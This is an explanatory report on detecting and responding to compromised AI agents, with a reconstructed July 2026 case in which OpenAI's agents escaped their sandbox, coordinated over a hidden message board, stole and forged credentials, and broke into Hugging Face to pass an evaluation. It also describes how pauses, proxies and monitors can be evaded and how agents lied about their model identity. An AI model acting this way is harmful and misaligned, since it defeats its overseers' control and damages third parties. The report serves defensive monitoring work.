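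When an agent gives no valid model name, the system compares its writing with samples from known models. It counts sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to distinctive ones. Using both stated names and writing style, the system identified the correct model out of 15 in 90–92% of runs on two kinds of decoy. Writing style alone was right in only 36–54% of runs, so most of the accuracy came from agents that stated their model truthfully.

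Another decoy identifies the harness, the software around the model. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords before the model sees them, so an agent that later presents a shortened password reveals which harness it uses. The decoy also delays one reply for 150 seconds to measure when the harness times out, and checks whether the harness makes several requests at once or one at a time. These tests correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

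An attacker can defeat much of this by telling the agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers gave six models a false name to use, the agents complied in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. Writing style alone still identified the right model 77% of the time, although the classifier had samples from every model, harness and task in this test. The researchers raised the overall accuracy to 79% by accepting a stated name only if they had writing samples from that model. But all three false names belonged to models outside their collection, so an attacker who chose one of the 15 models in it would probably get past the new rule.

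These methods are most useful to a fleet operator for recognising agents outside the known fleet. If the company's agents all run one model in one harness and a decoy records a different model or harness, the visitor is probably an outsider or an unlisted agent. If both match, the visitor could be an honest agent, a hijacked one, or an attacker using the same products. Even correctly identifying the model doesn't show who is responsible, because many people can use the same one.

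### Graded responses

A company can choose a response to suit the strength of the evidence:

- **Record more.** The company saves the agent's recent activity and logs its next actions in detail. This costs little, so the company can do it after every alarm, but it doesn't stop an attack.
- **Revoke one agent's access.** The credential store and other shared services refuse the agent's requests for a limited time.
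- **Isolate a host.** The company cuts the machine off from the network, which also stops the other agents on it.
- **Pause all copies.** The company stops every agent that runs the same model, or every agent that has read the same suspicious ticket.

Decoy's product has a similar scale of responses. When an agent calls a fake tool, the product pauses that agent for ten minutes. An operator can end the pause early or make it permanent. The operator can also turn on a "lockdown" setting, in which one alert pauses every agent. With ten false alarms a day, lockdown could stop the whole fleet for 100 minutes daily. An attacker could also keep the fleet paused by hijacking one agent and having it call fake tools repeatedly.

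The pause has two other weak points. Decoy stores the list of paused agents in a file in the user's home directory, so an agent that can edit that file might be able to unpause itself. The pause also covers only tools that run through Decoy's proxy, so an agent with another way to run commands could keep running them. A block at the credential store or network gateway would be harder for the agent to undo.

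*Optional Traps* recommends reversible responses that affect only the agent responsible, such as the paper's own 15-minute revocation. It warns that blocking a network address can also affect honest clients that share it. At the software company, blocking a host's address could stop all 20 agents on that host.

Restoring access automatically is convenient after a false alarm, but it also gives a hijacked agent its access back. If the planted ticket is still in the agent's working text, the agent may continue to follow it. The company could instead extend the block until a person reviews the alarm. At 11 alarms a day and 15 minutes per review, the reviews would take less than three hours of staff time a day.

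The company can keep observing the agent by redirecting it to an isolated copy of the system, as Roh and colleagues did with outside attackers. This is riskier with the company's own agents, because an honest agent redirected by mistake would appear to finish its work, but the work would exist only in the copy.

### A wrong pause or a late one

Acting on an alarm makes sense when the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that the response is justified, W the cost if it isn't, and D the loss it prevents if it is. The company should act when pD is greater than (1 − p)W, or equivalently when

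p > W / (W + D)

The following figures are invented, with an hour of one agent's work valued at $20:

| Response | Justified if the compromise affects | Cost if wrong | Loss prevented if right | Minimum p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one agent's access for 15 minutes | That agent | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| Isolate the host for an hour | Other agents on the host | $400 | $10,000 | 3.8% |
| Pause all 10,000 agents for an hour | Many hosts | $200,000 | $1 million | 17% |

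An alarm with a predictive value of 8% easily justifies revoking one agent's access, even though the alarm is probably false. Whether it justifies isolating the host depends on how often a compromise spreads there. If half of real compromises do, p is 4%, which is just enough. If one real compromise in 20 spreads to many hosts, a single alarm gives a p of 0.4% for pausing everything, far below the 17% required, so the company should wait for alarms from several hosts before doing that.

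Waiting for more evidence is also risky. Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that AI agents attacking a cloud account took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that defenders had only about eight minutes to respond. An alert that waited in a queue for half an hour would be too late, and alerts do get delayed, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, when escalation was slow. It therefore makes sense to automate the least disruptive response and leave the more disruptive ones to people who can be reached quickly.

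Researchers studied this trade-off long before AI agents existed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. A company running a fleet of agents could combine waiting with partial restrictions. For example, a suspect agent could keep editing files but be blocked from publishing releases until someone reviews the alarm.

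### Context bombs

Some decoys are meant to stop the agent without anyone having to respond. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) defines a context bomb as a short text that triggers an attacking agent's safety guardrails. Tracebit hides the text in a fake secret. When the agent reads the secret, the text enters the model's context, and the model may refuse to continue.

Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes how Tracebit tested the idea. Agents running five models attacked an imitation of a company's cloud account, which contained ten possible attack paths. Across 152 runs, some agents faced an environment without canaries and others one with a context bomb. The most reliable texts for Western models referred to dangerous biological topics, while those for Chinese models referred, in Chinese, to topics that are politically sensitive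 in China.

SecurityBrief UK lists the main results:

| Result | Without a context bomb | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Attacker gained administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Attacker compromised the account completely | 36% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none of the runs with it. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected of the five models.

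These figures come from Tracebit, which began selling the technique in the same week it published them. The environment without context bombs also had no canaries of any kind, so the test can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy around it. This matters because Tracebit also reports that merely signalling possible deception cut complete compromises from 20% to 3% in another test. The results for individual models are uncertain too. If the runs were split evenly, each model had about 15 per environment, and zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%.

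Tracebit did not test models with their safety guardrails removed, which a serious attacker could use. An attacker who knew about the technique could also filter out the text before the model read it.

A context bomb could be a poor choice for a company's own agents because it takes effect when an agent reads the decoy. An honest agent can read a canary key harmlessly, but reading a context bomb might make it abandon a legitimate task before anyone had judged whether it was compromised. However, the company knows which models it runs and could test the bomb's text on them first.

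In October 2026, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* extended the term "context bomb" to traps that waste an attacker's time or mislead it. Its comparison environment, unlike the earlier one, contained ordinary canaries. One trap was a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries, and some agents believed it and left those targets alone. Others lost time on false leads. With all nine traps present, GPT-6 Astra spent nearly nine times as long on its attacks and completed fewer than half as many objectives. But the fake report on its own helped Astra reach its objectives sooner. Tracebit ran each model only about ten times per scenario, all in one cloud environment, and excluded runs in which the model refused or the provider blocked it.

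### Official guidance on decoys

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run some of the largest trials of decoys. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that 121 organisations and 14 commercial providers took part, with ten product trials. Most of the organisations thought decoys could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of threat, but there were few measurements of results.

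The NCSC views deception positively overall but cautions that it is "not a magic fix". It found that organisations without a clear strategy risk installing tools that produce "noise rather than insight". A badly configured decoy can miss attacks, give a false sense of security or create an opening for attackers. Decoys need regular updates as networks change.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organisations prefer not to reveal that they use decoys, although there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know decoys are in use. A company could announce that it uses decoys without revealing where they are. The magazine also reports that the NCSC wants to build a national evidence base with at least 5,000 decoy systems on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks and 200,000 in cloud environments, plus two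 million honeytokens.

None of the five findings the magazine lists concerns AI agents, which industry guidance addresses more directly. Tracebit reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended building deception within 90 days and, after the Hugging Face incident, advised organisations to deploy decoys liberally. A company that follows this advice should first try a few decoys and measure how often its honest agents touch them, because each decoy it adds can add false alarms.

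## What raised the first alarm in real incidents?

Ordinary security monitoring raised the first automatic alarms in the best-documented real incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier but did not stop the agents. Six days after the attack ended, an alert about something else OpenAI's agents had done led the company to discover it.

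### Warning signs in May

The incident began in training runs that did not involve Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that on 8 May, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It tried to trick Artifactory, the agents' software repository, into fetching outside pages for it. The attempt failed but left a file in the repository. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had made the trick work and could reach the internet through the repository.

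Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. This was about two weeks after the first note and is the earliest sighting in OpenAI's account, which describes no response to it. On 11 June the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model with access to the same repository, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. That model later carried out most of the attack.

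### Two alerts that did not stop the agents

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking the hacking test ExploitGym exploited a flaw in the Artifactory repository and gave themselves administrator access. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the repository to post messages to each other and to reach the rest of the network.

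The sensor had worked, and the investigation had found the essential facts within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One possible reason is that scanning a network looks less alarming when the agent's assigned task is to hack something. Early on 29 June, agents ran their own code inside the repository, the first confirmed time they did so.

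OpenAI's monitoring systems raised the second alert on 5 July, after the agents sent so much traffic to Artifactory that it became unavailable late the previous day. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands. Agents had controlled the repository for almost nine days. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt repository came online, agents reached the internet again.

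OpenAI had repaired a server but not dealt with the agents' behaviour. It acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its importance, when they handled the outage. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had traced it on 27 June. With a shared record of past alerts, OpenAI could have connected these observations and seen that two alerts in nine days pointed to the same evaluation.

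### Two weeks without an alert

Agents set up their new message board on the afternoon of 8 July. OpenAI's account mentions no alert between 5 and 19 July, although during that time the agents did several things that authorised work should never involve.

On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. A blocked connection from a machine that should not be making any is a natural tripwire, but if the block alerts nobody, the agent is free to try another route. Also on 9 July, agents began trying to replace a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled. On 13 July, they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens, forged an administrator's token, and used it to query eight administrator-only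 functions.

Meanwhile, the agents were preparing to enter Hugging Face because they had concluded that it might host material that would help them pass their evaluation. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

### How Hugging Face noticed the break-in

The break-in began at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when a dataset file that agents had uploaded made one of Hugging Face's servers read and return its own settings, including passwords and keys. At 16:07 the agents ran their first command on such a server. By 22:43, a single stolen credential had given them administrator access to several groups of machines, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. An alert on the first file read would have given Hugging Face 18 hours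 to stop the agents from gaining that access.

Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July. A summary quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The daily totals, as given by noze, are very uneven:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
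| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and removing traces |

Most of the activity on the first day took place on other organisations' machines, where Hugging Face had no sensors. Hugging Face had its best chance of detecting the activity with its own sensors from 11 July onward.

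One early attempt in Hatagale should have stood out. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a security company's analysis of the timeline, reports that the agents first tried to make a server contact the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. The server refused because the address did not belong to Hugging Face. The agents then asked for a local file, which the server's filter did not check. A dataset would not normally point to that internal address, so an alert on the refusal would probably have caused few false alarms.

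Hugging Face did detect the attack from its own security logs. A language model sorts those logs to separate real signals from daily noise, and a correlation between several signals revealed the compromise, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company on having to connect "thousands of low-signal events" while the agents kept trying new paths.

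### Did the early alerts reach anyone?

Early signals appeared during the attack but reached the on-call staff too late. Hatagale reads Hugging Face's timeline as showing that the security software linked the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team. In noze's reading, several security layers produced signals, but nobody connected them during the attack.

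In both accounts, signals existed but their severity rating stayed too low. The accounts differ on whether the software had correlated those signals. Hugging Face's disclosure fits Hatagale's reading better, because the company credits the correlation of signals with exposing the attack. It also changed its alerting afterwards so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that paging had been a weak point.

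Neither Hatagale nor noze gives the time of the first signal, so the detection delay can't be calculated from their accounts. The last action Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut the agents' network access. The company therefore responded within about 58 hours of the first file read.

On 11 July the agents averaged 320 recovered actions an hour, or about one every 11 seconds. At that rate, even a 30-minute delay in reading an alert would have given them time for about 160 more.

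The number of actions also helped hide the important ones. Hatagale counts only 56 that moved data out of Hugging Face, about 0.3% of the total. The agents sent commands and results through public services with good reputations, so a sensor that looked for suspicious web addresses would have had little to flag. They also encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered with the encryption key.

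### What investigators could reconstruct

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack so fully partly because it had some of the agents' logs as well as its own. The agents had used an insecure code-testing service, run by an unrelated organisation, as their base. Hugging Face retrieved the logs from there while shutting down the attack and compared them with its own records. This showed steps the agents had taken on a machine it did not monitor.

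Hugging Face used AI to read this material and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. The first commercial models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A fleet operator should test its analysis model on real attack records in advance, since a refusal after the first alarm would delay any decision about which agents to stop.

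When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they ran on or whose they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected that roles associated with the research version of Artifactory were making unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. At first OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face.

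OpenAI says that attacks on its own systems triggered the alert, and that these attacks were not part of the chain of events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. None of OpenAI's sensors led the company to the Hugging Face attack while it was under way.

The alert also came before some of the worst damage of the day:

- At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
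- At 15:59, they took full control of the machine beneath one of Artifactory's containers.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account in Artifactory.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first recorded attempt to stop the runs. A quick, reversible block on the roles that had triggered the alert might have prevented some of this, although OpenAI doesn't report whether it considered one. The theft of sensor credentials also shows why a company should keep its monitoring system's keys apart from its other secrets. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used those credentials to interfere with the sensors.

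Most of this account of OpenAI's detection and response comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, whose staff examined the agents' behaviour independently, did not cover the attacks on OpenAI's own systems or the company's investigation. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's review, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent of each other.

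### The credentials that linked the two investigations

OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had kept in a stolen account on another company's storage platform. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in.

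Other evidence supported the match. Hugging Face had already found the same storage account in its investigation, as well as the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. It therefore had a clue pointing to OpenAI and might have traced the attack itself if OpenAI had not called.

The credentials connected the cases because each one was unique, like a separate canary key for each host, whereas a general description such as "AI agents stole cloud credentials" could have applied to many incidents. An organisation that investigates a compromised agent can search the agent's files for other organisations' credentials and ask those organisations whether they recognise them. OpenAI found the link partly by luck, because it was only trying to get the credentials revoked.

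### How long did detection take?

The delays ranged from about a day to two weeks. They depend on which act starts the clock:

| Noticed | What the agents had done | Who or what noticed | Signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Set up a message board | A team at OpenAI | Agent's use of the board and forbidden internet access | About 14 days after the first note |
| 27 June | Gained control of Artifactory | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Port sweep | Less than 28 hours |
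| 5 July | Kept control of Artifactory | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Alert after an outage | About 9 days |
| By 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's log analysis | Combination of weak signals | At most 58 hours to respond |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related calls | About 10 days after these attacks began |
| 20 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Matching credentials | About 9 days |

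The last two rows show why a single figure for detection delay can be misleading. The alert of 19 July came about ten days after the agents first attacked OpenAI's systems, but it may have come very soon after the calls that triggered it. The delay would be 72 days if counted from the first attempt to misuse Artifactory on 8 May. A company that reports a detection delay should therefore say which act it counts from.

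The underlying records can also differ. In noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the agents ran commands with full control of the outside testing service from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI says they first ran code there at 08:30. That difference of about four and a half hours is minor in a ten-day delay, but too large for a company measuring whether it responds within an hour.

Timing may have made the response harder. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a weekend, and all three of OpenAI's automatic alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday. Three alerts are too few to show a pattern, but a company that runs agents through the weekend needs someone available then with the authority to stop them.

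### Would other monitors have caught the agents sooner?

OpenAI believes that safeguards it uses elsewhere would have caught much of this behaviour. One is a model that reviews risky tool calls, available as the "auto-review" mode of its coding product, Codex. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about a different monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. It says the current version, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would put the page no later than early on 10 July, at least nine days before the alert OpenAI actually received.

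OpenAI ran these tests retrospectively on its own products. It knew which runs contained the attack, and it used hindsight to improve its methods for finding such behaviour. It does not report a false-alarm rate for either system. If each agent made 1,000 tool calls a day, a reviewer that wrongly flagged one call in 10,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms a day across the software company's fleet.

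OpenAI's third claim is less informative about detection. The company reports that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have marked the agents' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. But agents in ExploitGym are told to exploit software flaws, so such a filter could flag an agent that was following its instructions. A sensor has to take account of the target to distinguish an authorised attack on a test program from an unauthorised one on Hugging Face.

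Hatagale proposes a fairer test in which investigators replay the recorded attack, note which action first triggers each sensor, then run the same sensors on a day of ordinary work and count the false alarms. Measuring each sensor's delay in actions as well as hours makes sense because 1,000 actions might take one agent a week but a group of agents only a few hours. The test would still cover only one attack, and a sensor tuned to catch that attack might miss a different one.

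A faster alert would have helped only if staff had also responded differently. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had the alert and most of the relevant facts but let the run continue. Under the company's new rules, the teams it pages are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule might have changed the outcome in June more than a better sensor would have. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

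### Where decoys might have worked

The agents repeatedly tested the credentials they found, which suggests that canary credentials could have caught them. One agent confirmed that the 14 tokens from the public dataset worked before sharing them, and others checked stolen tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging system. Hatagale reports that one stolen secret at Hugging Face contained 136 keys. If one of those keys had been a canary, there is a reasonable chance the agents would have tried it.

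It might not have been the first alarm, though, because the agents could reach that secret only after they were inside. A decoy that sent an alert when read, placed among the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July, would have fired more than two and a half hours after the alert OpenAI had already received. At Hugging Face, a fake key in the settings that the agents read on 11 July would have given much earlier warning if they had tried it.

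Decoys can also sit on the public internet rather than inside one organisation. In 2024 Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, built a public honeypot to look for AI agents among the attackers that reach exposed machines. A honeypot like this can include instructions that a language model might follow and an ordinary program would ignore. A reply that follows them suggests a language model is involved, but the lack of such a reply proves little, because an agent may also ignore the instructions.

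A generic public honeypot would probably have missed the July agents, because they did not attack exposed machines at random. They chose the outside testing service because it was connected with the kind of benchmark they were trying to pass, and they searched public pages for credentials to services they wanted to use. They would have been much more likely to come across a fake benchmark server or a canary token in a public dataset. Even then, the decoy's operator would have learned only that someone had used it, and might have needed help from others to find out who.

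A security vendor outside both companies collected evidence while the attack was going on. Its sponsored article in SC Media, *Dead drops in public*, describes two public repositories where the agents stored tools, commands and stolen files. The vendor's monitoring listed 544 items there and retrieved 510. Their upload times cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so even this large collection showed only a small part of the attack.

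### The incidents nobody notices

Published incidents can show how some compromises were detected, but not how often sensors fail, because undetected compromises are missing from the record. Suppose a company has 100 compromised agents in a year. It detects 20 after one day and 20 after ten days, and never detects the other 60. Its reports would show an average detection delay of 5.5 days and leave out the 60 it missed.

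Some of the activity in the OpenAI case was nearly missed. On 26 May, agents used publicly exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face under other people's accounts, then set up a program there to relay their web traffic. OpenAI described this activity publicly only after the July attack led it to search its records, and it has no evidence that the two were connected. The same search found that agents had first written a file to Artifactory on 20 April, more than a month before the internal team's sighting.

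The known cases are probably noisier than the rest. OpenAI's agents scanned a network, overloaded a server and left thousands of messages. A single agent that used one stolen key and then returned to its task would have produced none of these signals. Companies also decide what to publish, and an organisation that can't explain an alert may have nothing to report.

Evaluations can provide a better count, because the organisation knows how many runs it started. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity evaluation it had run 122 times with several models. According to Arctic Wolf's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Really Tells Us* (2026), agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of those runs (about 8%), and in the most serious case an agent tried to insert malicious code. Almost all of the unauthorised action came from one model, Anthropic's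 Mythos 5, so 8% is not a rate for AI agents in general. It also counts only what the institute found.

Such rates don't apply directly to deployed agents, because OpenAI's July agents were taking a hacking test without the safeguards that its customers' agents have. In the company's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software it uses in production cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. Deployed agents may misbehave much less often, but they also handle customers' tickets and other material that an attacker can tamper with. A company could estimate how many compromises its own sensors miss by running its tests with planted instructions without telling the people who monitor the alerts.
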